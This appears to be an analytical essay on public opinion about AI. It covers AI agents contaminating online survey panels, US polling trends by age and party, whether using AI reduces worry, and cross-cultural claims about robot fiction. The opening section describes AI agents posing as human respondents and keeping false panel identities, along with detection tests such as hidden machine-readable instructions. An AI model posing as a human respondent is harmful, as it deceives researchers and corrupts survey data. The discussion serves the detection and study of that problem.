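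Opt-in panels now have to deal with AI respondents. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that could complete surveys with coherent, plausible answers. The study shows that AI can pass as a human respondent, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) gave 12 AI-detection tests to AI agents and to 211 people who took the survey in person, then kept the five that worked. One checked for unnatural typing, and another hid instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read. Only 2.4% of the people failed at least one of the five tests, while every commercial agent working without human help did.

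The failure rate on seven online platforms ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The formula for correcting a classifier's errors also works here. If the tests catch every agent and wrongly flag 2.4% of people, the true shares would be

- Prolific: (0.06 − 0.024) ÷ (1 − 0.024) = 3.7%
- Mechanical Turk: (0.41 − 0.024) ÷ (1 − 0.024) = 39.5%

The samples were small, at 76 to 205 people per platform, so these estimates are rough. They may also be too high, because some people online could have failed by pasting in text they had looked up.

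Another study found far less AI-written text. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies contained text that a human probably hadn't written. The figure was 16% on Mechanical Turk. Prolific paid for the study and supplied the detection tool, which outside researchers can't examine. The participants also had high approval ratings from earlier surveys, which would tend to exclude the worst cases. Still, both studies found Mechanical Turk by far the most contaminated platform.

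Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an AI answer. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish between people who get help from a chatbot, agents that complete a survey when someone gives them a link, and agents that maintain a false identity on a panel without human involvement. They argue that Westwood demonstrated only that an agent can complete a survey. The distinction is useful, although one co-author works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

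Help from chatbots seems much more common than fully automated answers. In a pilot study described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of Prolific participants tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open-ended question, though some may have had innocent reasons. In a survey of about 800 Prolific participants reported by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, about a third admitted using AI for open-ended questions. Most opinion poll questions only require choosing an answer from a list, so people have less reason to ask a chatbot for help.

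Answers written by AI could be a particular problem for polls about AI, because many such answers might make the public look more comfortable with AI than it is. Zhang and colleagues asked participants how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.47 among responses that failed the tests and 1.04 among those that passed. Mechanical Turk participants gave a much higher average rating than people tested in person, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers removed the flagged responses.

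Contamination at the level found on most platforms would not reverse a large majority. Verasight, which ran the 2025 pause poll, had a failure rate of 8.6%, or about 6.4% after the same correction. Its poll found 66.7% support for a pause. If 6.4% of those poll answers also came from AI, support among real people would be (66.7 − 6.4) ÷ 93.6 = 64% if all the AI answers favoured a pause, and 66.7 ÷ 93.6 = 71% if none did.

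Probability panels are harder to cheat because people can't sign themselves up. Kennedy calculates that someone running five bots on opt-in surveys could make $30,000 a month if each bot completed 200 surveys a day at $1 apiece. A member of Pew's panel who let AI answer everything would earn about $22.

Some companies have stopped polling people and instead ask an AI model how the public would answer, a method called "silicon sampling". Kennedy says studies of the method, including Pew's own, have found that it stereotypes groups, represents Republicans less well than Democrats and understates how much people disagree.

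## How worried the public is, and whether familiarity helps

About half of American adults say AI worries them more than it excites them. That share jumped in 2023 and has hardly moved since, although some other measures of opinion worsened in 2025 and 2026. People who use AI are more hopeful about it than people who don't, but they expect just as much harm to jobs and privacy. Concern among the public as a whole has not fallen as AI tools have spread.

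### Five years of polling

The longest of the American series is Pew's, which has asked people in six surveys how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel (Pew Research Center, 2026).

| Survey dates | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
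| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Almost all of the rise came between December 2022 and August 2023. Pew's change in wording can't explain that jump, because only the 2021 survey used the old wording.

A change between two surveys has a larger margin of error than either survey alone:

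margin for the change = √(first margin² + second margin²).

The margin of error was 1.6 points in 2025, according to Mahoning Matters, and 1.8 points in 2026, so the margin for the change between them is √(1.6² + 1.8²) = 2.4 points. The rise from 50% to 52% is smaller than that and could be chance. The 14-point jump in 2023 is too large to be chance, because even if each of those surveys had a margin of 3 points, the margin for the change would be only 4.2 points.

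Three other pollsters have each repeated a question more recently. Gallup (2026), with Bentley University, asks whether AI does more harm than good. The Quinnipiac University Poll asks the same about people's day-to-day lives, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center asks about AI's impact on the United States over the next 10 years.

| Pollster | Earlier negative share | Latest negative share | Latest sample |
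|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 31% (2025) | 39% (May 2026) | 3,270 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) | 1,397 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 41.9% (February–March 2026) | 39.5% (June–July 2026) | 1,320 |

The first two changes are too big to put down to sampling. If every survey had a margin of 4 points, the margin for a change would be 5.7. (Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) calls the Quinnipiac change an 11% increase, but it is 11 percentage points, or a quarter.)

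Gallup's increase depends partly on the starting year. Its figure was 40% in 2023, so opinion improved for a while and then returned to roughly where it had been. Comparing 2026 only with 2025 would therefore suggest a surge of hostility.

The wording of Pew's question may explain why its figure stayed flat in a year when two others rose. Pew asks whether concern or excitement is stronger, so a person who goes from slightly more concerned than excited to terrified gives the same answer both times. The other two figures measure expectations of harm, which can also rise without changing that answer.

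Annenberg's surveys cover only four months, but the same 1,241 people answered both. The share of them expecting a negative impact fell by 1.4 points, with a margin of error running from a fall of 5.1 points to a rise of 2.3. Among the same people, opposition to new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61%, far more than sampling error could explain. The surveys could therefore detect a large change in opinion, but they showed none in people's general expectations of AI.

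### Large movements behind a flat average

Pew's total has been stable since 2023 because some groups became more worried while others became less so. The figures by age come from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026). The figures by party come from *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) and from Roser, who reports the party results Pew published in September 2026. Each party includes independents who lean towards it.

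| More concerned than excited | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 47% | 55% |
| Aged 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 48% | 51% |
| Aged 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 52% | 47% |
| Aged 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 56% | 59% |
| Democrats | 31% | 46% | 51% | 56% |
| Republicans | mid-40s | 59% | 50% | 49% |

(The Republican figure for 2023 follows from the 9-point fall that Anderson and Bishop report. For 2021, Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) puts Republicans about 15 points above Democrats.)

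Democrats are now more worried about AI than Republicans, although Republicans were much more worried three years earlier. The gap in the 2026 sample is 7 points. If each party makes up about half of that sample, the margin of error for the gap is about 3.6 points, so the gap is probably real.

This reversal is hard to explain by a single cultural source, such as *The Terminator*. Democrats and Republicans grew up with the same films. A constant influence on both parties can help explain why many people in each are worried, but not why one party became more worried between 2023 and 2026 while the other became less worried.

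The age figures also count against the idea that *The Terminator* made people worry about AI. Americans aged 50 to 64 in 2026 were between about 8 and 22 when the film came out. Their age group was among the most worried in 2023, which could have supported the idea then. Since 2023, however, concern has fallen by 12 points in that group and risen by 13 points among adults under 30, who were all born long after the film.

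An explanation based on the press fits the difference between the parties better, because their supporters use different media. Earlier studies found left-leaning outlets more critical of AI, so Democrats may have read more criticism. But this differs from the popular claim that a generally hostile press frightens everybody.

Political loyalty may also affect how people see AI. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the parties had roughly the same view of AI companies in 2024, but that Democrats had almost no favourable view of them by 2026. It connects the change to the Trump administration's support for AI. People who dislike the president may have turned against a technology he promotes, and his supporters may have warmed to it.

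That can't be the full explanation either. Concern among Democrats had already risen by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, when Joe Biden was president. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's two surveys, Republican opposition to local data centres rose from 39% to 54% in four months, although the administration wanted more of them built. Independents can also be as negative as Democrats. Fox News (2026) found in April that 64% of independent voters and 61% of Democratic voters had an unfavourable view of AI.

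The size of the party gap depends on the question. In a September AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. But when Annenberg asked in the summer about AI's impact on the country, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected it to be negative, a difference within the margin of error.

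Some of the larger gaps between Democrats and Republicans may reflect opinions of the government as well as of AI. In the Annenberg survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Some Democrats may have answered this way because they disapprove of the administration in general.

### What people worry about

The main polls of 2026 each asked about only some of the possible harms, so any ranking of them has to combine different questions. Two more polls add to the ranking. Konduparty (2026) describes a Reuters/Ipsos survey about job losses, and Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, presents a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine *The Argument*.

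| Worry | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer jobs in the country | 71% expect this over the next 20 years | Pew Research Center, June |
| Privacy and data security | 69% expect a negative impact | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July |
| Children's safety online | 61% expect a negative impact | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July |
| Job loss in one's own household | 53% are worried | Konduparty |
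| AI threatening human survival | 38% are very concerned, 35% somewhat | Roser, from a September Quinnipiac poll |
| Human extinction because of AI | 27% of voters think it likely | Jain, May–June |

These percentages measure different things. Someone near retirement might expect fewer jobs without worrying about it, whereas the survival figure measures worry directly. The fact that 73% are at least somewhat concerned about human survival therefore doesn't show that it is the public's top worry.

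People are less pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs when the question is closer to their own lives. Nationally, 71% expect fewer jobs, and 53% worry about their household. In the spring, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 41% of employed people were worried about losing their own job or some of their hours. People often think misfortunes are more likely to happen to others, and they seem to think the same about losing a job to AI.

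However, worry about jobs has risen on every measure that pollsters have repeated. In Pew's surveys, the share of people expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026) reports that the share in Quinnipiac's surveys rose from 56% to 70% in under a year. Over the same period, the share of employed people concerned that AI would make their own job obsolete rose from 21% to 30%, according to TechSpot.

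Fears of AI like that in *The Terminator* are also common. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. But in Quinnipiac's September poll, more respondents worried about people misusing AI than about AI agents acting on their own.

Extinction seems to have little influence on people's political priorities. In *The Argument*'s poll, 27% of voters thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain puts the share who expected extinction without ranking AI that high at 25%, which allows a rough comparison:

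- expected extinction: (27 − 25) ÷ 27 = 7% named AI as a top issue
- everyone else: (6 − 2) ÷ 73 = 5% named AI as a top issue

With figures rounded to whole numbers, those two results are practically the same. Jain's claim in the title that these voters "don't care" goes too far, because they could choose only two issues and most people have living costs to worry about. They may also think extinction is a long way off, or that their vote can't prevent it. Still, if fear of extinction were the main source of public hostility to AI, people who expect extinction should be much more likely to make AI a priority.

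The best evidence that film-like fears matter comes from questions about what the government should do. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers. Most also wanted the government to limit environmental harm and help the economy grow. About half considered promoting innovation that important, and slightly fewer said so of competing with China.

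Human control therefore ties with jobs as the top priority for government. Some respondents were probably thinking of runaway machines, but the phrase also covers a computer that rejects job applicants or picks military targets without anyone checking. As with careful management of AI, hardly anyone opposes human control.

Worry about losing control of AI is widespread, and not limited to science fiction fans. But it isn't the single most common worry, and people also mention many that don't come from films about killer robots. When asked about AI, for example, a truck driver in Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders about self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 all day and night.

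Most people want AI to develop more slowly. In an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, 64% thought development was too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow (margin of error 2.9 points). CBS News summarises its September poll as showing that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Quinnipiac also found that month that more people wanted companies to slow down than to stop.

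### Do people who use AI worry less?

The claim that familiarity reduces fear of AI has some support. Annenberg asked people how often they had used AI in the past month and what effects they expected from it over the next 10 years. In the table, "light users" are people who had used it up to "a few times", and "heavy users" are people who had used it "many times" or almost every day.

| Expected effect | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
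|---|---|---|---|
| Negative for the United States | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Negative for education | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Negative for jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Negative for privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| Positive for medical research | 31% | 52% | 72% |

(The last row comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey and the others from its summer one.)

Heavy users were less negative about AI's overall impact than non-users, and the 25-point gap is far outside the margin of error of about 10 points. But heavy users were evenly split, with 29% expecting a positive impact and 29% a negative one. Use made no visible difference to views on jobs and privacy.

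The pattern suggests that users see more benefits in AI but no fewer of its main dangers. Someone who uses a chatbot to write reports every day knows it is useful, and may also expect it to replace people paid to write them. Among people in work, about 42% of heavy users were worried about their own job or hours in the spring, compared with about 46% of non-users. The survey included fewer than 200 non-users, so this small gap is weak evidence of a real difference between the groups.

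Even the gap in overall opinion doesn't prove that using AI makes people like it. People who already like a technology are more likely to try it, and some non-users avoid AI because they object to it.

Comparing age groups gives the opposite result. In Annenberg's summer survey, only 15% of adults under 30 had not used AI in the past month, against 34% of those aged 65 and over. Yet 47% of the younger group expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 30% of the older group. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) also reports that young adults are the most likely to think AI will be bad for society and for themselves. If familiarity were the main influence on opinion, young adults should be among the least worried.

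*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found that people who knew less about AI were typically more willing to use it. The paper combined data from several countries with six further studies. The researchers attribute the pattern to a sense of magic, since someone who doesn't know how a program writes a poem is more likely to be awed by it. The link was weaker for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities.

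People can be willing to use AI and still fear it. Differences in how much people feared AI's impact on humanity did not explain the link between their knowledge of AI and their willingness to use it. So the study doesn't show that education frightens people, but it does count against the idea that the public would embrace AI if it understood the technology. Andrew Ng's training courses might make people better at using AI and also less impressed by it.

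Researchers have found no effect of familiarity on some narrower fears. In the 2023 survey about the presidential election, for example, people who had used AI tools were about as worried about AI misinformation as those who hadn't.

### How use and worry can rise together

National figures also show no calming effect. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports that the share of Americans using AI for research rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026. Quinnipiac's measure of pessimism rose by 11 points over the same period. Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026) reports that chatbot use rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026. Pew's measure of concern hardly changed in that time.

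These trends and the finding that users are more favourable can both be true. In the invented example below, users are always 15 points less worried than non-users.

| | Users | Worried users | Non-users | Worried non-users | Worried overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 40% of adults | 40% of them | 60% of adults | 55% of them | 49% |
| Second year | 60% of adults | 50% of them | 40% of adults | 65% of them | 56% |

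If using AI makes people less worried, and this explains the whole 15-point gap, then one adult in five taking up AI between the two years would lower overall worry by 0.20 × 15 = 3 percentage points. If something else, such as news of job cuts, also made both users and non-users 10 points more worried, overall worry would rise by 7 points, even though familiarity reduced worry as its supporters say.

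Real figures give an idea of how much familiarity could do. BusinessGhana's *As more Americans adopt AI tools* reports that the share who had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27% between Quinnipiac's two surveys. If taking up AI reduced pessimism by as much as the 25-point gap between Annenberg's non-users and heavy users, those new users would have lowered the national figure by

0.06 × 25 = 1.5 percentage points.

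Pessimism rose by 11 points. Even on this generous assumption, the effect of new users would have been small compared with whatever was making people more pessimistic.

The share of users who are worried can also rise without anyone changing their mind. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 12 of the 40 users are worried (30%), as are 42 of the 60 non-users (70%). Then 20 non-users, 10 of them worried, start using AI. The worried share rises to 37% among users (22 of 60) and 80% among the remaining non-users (32 of 40), although the total is still 54 out of 100. Headlines about users turning against AI could therefore reflect the arrival of less enthusiastic users.

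Following individuals over time avoids this problem. Annenberg surveyed the same people twice, four months apart, about their AI use and expectations. Its data could show whether those who took up AI became more favourable, but its published tables don't make that comparison. Four months may also have been too short for views to change, and more people stopped using AI than started. The share who had not used it in the past month rose from 16% to 21%, perhaps because the second survey took place in the summer, when many students and teachers were on holiday.

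An experiment would be better still. Researchers could give a random half of a group of non-users free access to an AI assistant and some help using it, then compare the two halves' opinions six months later. They would need to ask about general opinion and also about jobs and privacy, which still worry current users.

### Does the timing fit events?

A lot happened in AI between the two Pew surveys that show the jump. The first, in December 2022, began 12 days after ChatGPT's release, before most people had tried it. By the second, Microsoft and Google had announced chatbots, OpenAI had released GPT-4, thousands of people had signed the letter calling for a pause, and Hollywood's writers and actors had gone on strike, partly over AI. News sites were also publishing far more articles about AI and describing it as a danger more often.

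Any of these could have worried people, and Pew's two surveys can't separate their effects. The killer-doll film *M3GAN* and a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain both came out between the two surveys. Few people would credit these films with a 14-point change in national opinion, but their timing fits the change as well as GPT-4's does.

The growth in job worries since 2024 is easier to connect to AI, because the survey question was about what AI would do. It is harder to connect to actual unemployment, since Konduparty's report on household job worries links to news that the United States added 172,000 jobs in May 2026 and that unemployment was steady. People may have been reacting to warnings from executives and economists, changes in their own workplaces or what the newest models could do. They were also forecasting the next 20 years, so their worries could grow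 without a rise in current unemployment.

The security incidents of summer 2026 seem the events most likely to have increased fear of losing control of AI, but the latest surveys from Gallup, Pew and Annenberg were too early to measure public reaction to the attack on Hugging Face. Gallup's took place in May, Pew's in June, and Annenberg's ended on 19 July, three days before "Skynet Day". Pew's finding that Democrats are now the more worried party also comes from the June survey, even though Pew published it in September.

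The autumn polls came later, and YouGov described concerns as "rising quickly" in the headline for its survey of 18–21 September. The incidents may well have contributed, but by then the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had also called for a slowdown, the president had called the danger a hoax, and candidates were arguing about data centres before the midterm elections. One or more of these could explain a rise in worry between June and September.

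If something dramatic happens during a survey, pollsters can compare people interviewed just before it with similar people interviewed just after, which leaves much less time for other events to affect their answers. They can also ask people whether they have heard of the event, although those who follow the news may already differ from those who don't. Interviewing Annenberg's panel again would be particularly useful, because its members described their expectations of AI twice before the attack.

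## Do countries differ because of their stories about machines?

In a survey that ended in March 2020, people in Singapore, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were far more favourable to AI than people in the United States or Britain. That gap is the best evidence for the claim that Western myths make people fear machines. But several other countries don't fit the claim, and the large surveys of opinion on AI didn't record which stories people grew up with.

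### Why Japan is supposed to be different

A well-known version of the claim comes from Joi Ito's Wired essay *Why Westerners Fear Robots and the Japanese Do Not* (2018). Ito, who then ran the MIT Media Lab, gives two main reasons why people in the West are warier of robots.

One reason is religion. In Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion, spirits live in everything, including rocks and tools, and humans are not especially important. Judaism and Christianity set humans apart from the rest of nature. The other reason is slavery. Western slave owners feared revolt, and Ito wonders whether that fear now feeds the fear of robots. The history of the word "robot" fits this idea, since it comes from a Czech word for forced labour and the robots in Čapek's *R.U.R.* rebel.

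Ito also points to Japan's friendlier fiction. The comic-book robot Astro Boy is a hero, and the city of Niiza has officially registered him as a resident. The full text on the MIT Media Lab website quotes Astro Boy's creator, Osamu Tezuka, as saying that robots in Japan met "no resistance, simply quiet acceptance".

The essay contains anecdotes and guesses but no survey data. It also describes Shinto as Japan's official religion, although the country's 1947 constitution separates religion from the state.

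*Does Japan really have robot mania?* (MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho, 2008) gives a more scholarly account. In Genesis, God creates humans in his own image, so a devout Jew, Christian or Muslim might think that building a humanlike robot usurps God's role. Neo-Confucian teaching, which was influential in pre-industrial Japan, has no creator God and no sharp line between mind and matter. But the researchers also warn against exaggerating the contrast. Few Japanese people now take Shinto or Buddhism literally, and Japan's robot stories contain some unease about people's wish to dominate the machines they create.

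### Rebellious robots in India and Japan

If the claim is true, people in countries with more stories of machine rebellion should be more afraid of AI. Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, surveyed about 500 people in each of France, India, Japan and the United States, asking which stories about AI in war had influenced them most. In France, India and the United States, the story of a superintelligence overthrowing its creators came second, behind the story of AI providing better weapons. In Japan, the overthrow story had little influence, and 34% of respondents said that none of the four stories had influenced them.

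That supports the idea that Japan's stories are different, but the Indian responses don't fit the rest of the claim. More than a quarter of the Indian respondents named works of popular culture, mostly films such as *Robot*, *2.0* and *Ra.One*, which echo the Western story of machines rising up. Only 9% said no story had influenced them. Yet the Indian respondents were the most positive about AI of the four groups.

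Most of the Japanese comments on AI weapons were negative, so being comfortable with fictional robots like Astro Boy evidently doesn't make people want armed ones. Some people objected to war itself, which has more to do with Japan's history since 1945 than with robots.

### The early robot studies

Researchers who expected to find Japanese enthusiasm for robots often did not find it. *A cross-cultural study on attitudes towards robots* (Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues, 2005) surveyed 53 Japanese people, 24 Dutch people and 19 Chinese people living in the Netherlands. The Japanese participants were more worried than the other two groups about robots' influence on society. The researchers suggested that people who see robots more often know more about their limits.

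Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues (2007) ran a larger study, *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo*, with 467 people from seven countries. Americans were the least negative about interacting with robots. The Japanese were less negative than the Germans and the Chinese, and about as negative as the British. The Japanese were also the most uneasy about robots with emotions, although only their difference from the Germans was statistically significant. The Chinese were more negative about interacting with robots than the British and Americans, which is evidence against the idea that East Asian culture makes people comfortable with robots.

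Neither study is strong evidence about whole nations. Most participants in the first were students, and about half of those in the second came from online fan groups for Aibo, Sony's robot dog. The second paper's tables also contradict each other. One gives the Japanese an average score of 1.75 for interacting with robots, but another gives 3.23 for the Aibo fans and 2.07 for the rest, and the overall average can't be lower than both.

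Later studies compared what people say with how quickly they associate ideas. In an implicit association test, people sort words and pictures using two keys. Someone who links robots with bad things should sort faster when "robot" and "bad" share a key. MacDorman and colleagues gave such tests to staff at one Japanese and one American university. Both groups associated pleasant things more with humans than with robots, and weapons more with robots than with humans.

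*A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* (Diana, Kawahara and colleagues, 2022) found something similar among 320 people. The Japanese were more positive about robots than the Dutch on a questionnaire, but the two groups were equally positive on the implicit test. One possible reason is that Japanese people think of their country as robot-friendly and answer accordingly. The claim about Japan might then help produce the survey results that seem to confirm it. But psychologists disagree about how much implicit tests reveal, so the questionnaire result may still be the better guide to opinion.

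### Opinion in 20 economies

Rice and Wu (2025), in *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence*, analysed a much larger survey by Pew. Between December 2019 and March 2020, Pew asked 32,330 adults in 20 economies whether AI had mostly been good or bad for society. These are some of the results, leaving out people who chose neither answer.

| Economy | Said AI was good for society |
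|---|---|
| India | 84.5% |
| Singapore | 82.7% |
| Taiwan | 80.1% |
| South Korea | 78.4% |
| Japan | 77.9% |
| Spain | 73.5% |
| Sweden | 73.5% |
| Italy | 70.2% |
| United States | 56.3% |
| Malaysia | 54.3% |
| United Kingdom | 54.2% |
| France | 43.4% |

The top five were all in Asia, which fits the claim. But Malaysia was level with Britain, and Sweden and Spain were much closer to Japan than to France, even though Swedes and Spaniards share the West's religious heritage and have seen the same Hollywood films as the French.

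Differences between economies explained only 5% to 7% of the variance in opinion, a measure of how much individuals differ. That sounds as if nationality hardly matters, but a small share of the variance can go with a large gap between countries. Take two invented countries of equal size, where 78% and 52% of people are favourable. The average is 65%, each country is 13 points away from it, and the share that country explains is

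0.13² ÷ (0.65 × 0.35) = 7.4%.

A 26-point gap therefore produces a figure of about 7%, because each country has many people on both sides. The result from the 20 economies means that nationality is a poor guide to what any one person thinks. It also limits what national stories could explain, because the 5% to 7% includes the effects of every other difference between countries.

Rice and Wu's results also allow a rough test of the religious explanation. In 11 of the 20 economies, including the United States and South Korea, more religious people were less favourable to AI. In Japan they seemed slightly more favourable, but the difference could easily be due to chance. These results don't rule the explanation out, because a religious tradition can influence people who don't practise it. Research by Ikari and colleagues, which Rice and Wu cite, offers some support for it. Religious people in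 Japan felt more moral concern for robots than other Japanese people did, while religious Americans felt less than other Americans. However, moral concern for robots is not the same as optimism about AI.

### Optimism about science

*Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) uses newer data from the World Values Survey, an international project on people's beliefs. The data are provisional and cover 40,960 people in 24 countries, where interviewing began in 2024 or 2025. Asked whether AI was good or bad for humanity, 57% of those who took a side said it was good.

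The best predictor of that answer was whether people thought science and technology were making the world better. Given one favourable and one unfavourable person, the researchers' full model identified the favourable one 76.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Without the question about science, the figure fell to 74.7%. The drop is small partly because other answers contain some of the same information. But no other question was as consistently useful, and the science question was among the ten best predictors in every country in at least some of the models.

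The researchers also grouped the countries by their values, without using opinions of AI. The last column shows how much more likely people were to view AI favourably if they were one standard deviation more optimistic about science than others in their country.

| Group | Countries | Favourable to AI | Link with optimism about science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious and traditional | Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia, Morocco | 65.7% | No clear link |
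| Mixed | Bolivia, Colombia, Côte d'Ivoire, Guatemala, Kenya, Malaysia, Nigeria, Pakistan, Peru, South Africa | 57.3% | +8 points |
| Secular and liberal | Andorra, Canada, Greece, Japan, Singapore, Slovakia, Sweden, Taiwan, Thailand, United States | 61.0% | +14 points |

Japan and Taiwan are in the same group as the United States and Sweden, so these values don't divide East from West. The most favourable group is made up of four mostly Muslim countries, even though Islam also has the creator God and the ban on idols that are supposed to make humanlike machines disturbing. That group's figure is less reliable than the others, though, because more people there had never heard of AI and so weren't counted.

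Individual values didn't explain much of the difference in people's opinions of AI either. Flanders and Nungsari divided all the respondents into 11 types by their values and social position, and the type explained only 0.7% of the variance.

This evidence doesn't rule out an influence from stories. Reading *Astro Boy* as a child, for example, could make someone more optimistic about science. The researchers' themes cover religion, politics, education and news, but not fiction.

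### Killer robots in nine countries

Opinion of military AI is a useful test because military AI is the use closest to *The Terminator*. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) draws on an online survey that Ipsos ran in January 2026, with 1,000 people each in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries. They rated six military uses of AI on a scale of 1 to 7. The uses ranged from analysing satellite pictures to destroying enemy units without human intervention.

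The autonomous system was the least popular use in every country, including China and Taiwan. People there were more supportive of military AI in general and distinguished less between lethal and non-lethal uses. But they also preferred to keep a human in charge of killing, which suggests that this preference doesn't depend on Western myths.

Belief in AI's benefits to society was the best predictor of support for military AI. Each extra point of belief on a seven-point scale went with 0.45 points more support, compared with 0.17 for each point of willingness to use military force. People who saw more risks in AI were also slightly more supportive, perhaps because they wanted their own country to keep up with its rivals. Moral opposition to autonomous weapons did not predict overall support, though it did predict opposition to the fully autonomous system.

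Only about 5% of the variance in support was between countries. Controlling for individual attitudes, such as optimism about AI and hawkishness, cut that variation by almost half, so the countries differed partly because these attitudes were more common in some than in others. The survey can't show why they were more common there.

### Money, trust and the press

Income, economic growth, press freedom and trust in institutions could also explain why countries differ, but each fits only some of the 20 economies.

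- **Income.** People in poorer countries may see more to gain from new technology. That would suit India, but Singapore is one of the richest places in the world and was almost as favourable.
- **Growth.** People whose lives have improved quickly may associate technology with progress. Japan and Italy were favourable after decades of slow growth.
- **Press freedom.** A government that controls the media can keep out criticism of AI, and news about AI is milder in China than in North America. But Taiwan and Sweden have free media and were favourable as well.
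- **Trust.** People who trusted their country's institutions were more favourable in 17 of the 20 economies. Each extra point on a four-point scale of trust multiplied the odds of a favourable answer by 1.66, enough to turn a 56% chance into 68%.

Trust is the best-supported explanation for the differences between countries, but it doesn't account for all of them. Differences between economies still explained about 5% of the variance after Rice and Wu controlled for trust, education, religion and views of science.

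Experience of automation could also explain differences between countries. MacDorman and colleagues report that Japan had ten times as many industrial robots per person as the United States by 2000, and that Japanese companies tended to retrain workers replaced by robots, while American companies more often dismissed them. A Japanese car worker could therefore have had a good reason to like robots that had nothing to do with Shinto.

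Twenty countries are too few to separate so many overlapping causes. Researchers could learn more from families who move. If childhood stories matter, people of Japanese descent who grew up in the United States with Japanese comics should be more at ease with AI than those who grew up there without them. Both groups would have the same government, economy and news, though parents who pass on the comics may pass on other attitudes too. Changes over time are also useful evidence, since ancient myths can't explain why American concern about AI jumped in 2023.

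### Are the answers comparable?

Survey wording can also create differences between countries. Translations need to keep the same meaning and overtones, and Flanders and Nungsari could not test whether the World Values Survey's translations did. Pew's 2019–20 question described AI as "computer systems designed to imitate human behaviors", which may have made people think of humanlike robots. If Westerners find those especially disturbing, the wording could have widened the gap with Asia.

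People also use answer scales differently. Bode and colleagues cite research showing that East Asians tend to avoid extreme answers. Suppose that 70% of people in two countries like AI and 30% dislike it. In one country they answer 5 or 1 on a five-point scale, and in the other they answer 4 or 2. The averages are

- 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8
- 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.4

The second country looks less enthusiastic even though opinion is identical in both. Jungherr and colleagues checked for this kind of problem and found they could compare countries' averages only if they kept lethal and non-lethal uses separate.

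A choice between "good" and "bad" avoids the problem of extreme answers, but the result then depends on how undecided people are counted. About 14% of Pew's respondents didn't choose either answer, and including them lowers the overall favourable share from 65% to 56%. In the World Values Survey, interviewers could record that someone had not heard of AI, yet the data for Morocco and Singapore show nobody in that category. The question was probably asked or coded differently there, since it is hard to believe that every Moroccan in the sample had heard of AI.

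Online polls can also mislead in poorer countries, because the people who join survey panels there tend to be educated city dwellers. For example, if 30% of a country's adults are graduates, and 80% of graduates and 60% of other adults like AI, then 66% of all adults like it. An online poll in which 80% of respondents are graduates would report 76%. This could inflate figures such as the 83% of Chinese respondents that David Sacks cited, but the error could also run the other way. In Pew's Indian sample, more educated people were slightly less favourable to AI, so an online poll there could understate enthusiasm.

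## Do experts and the public disagree about AI risk?

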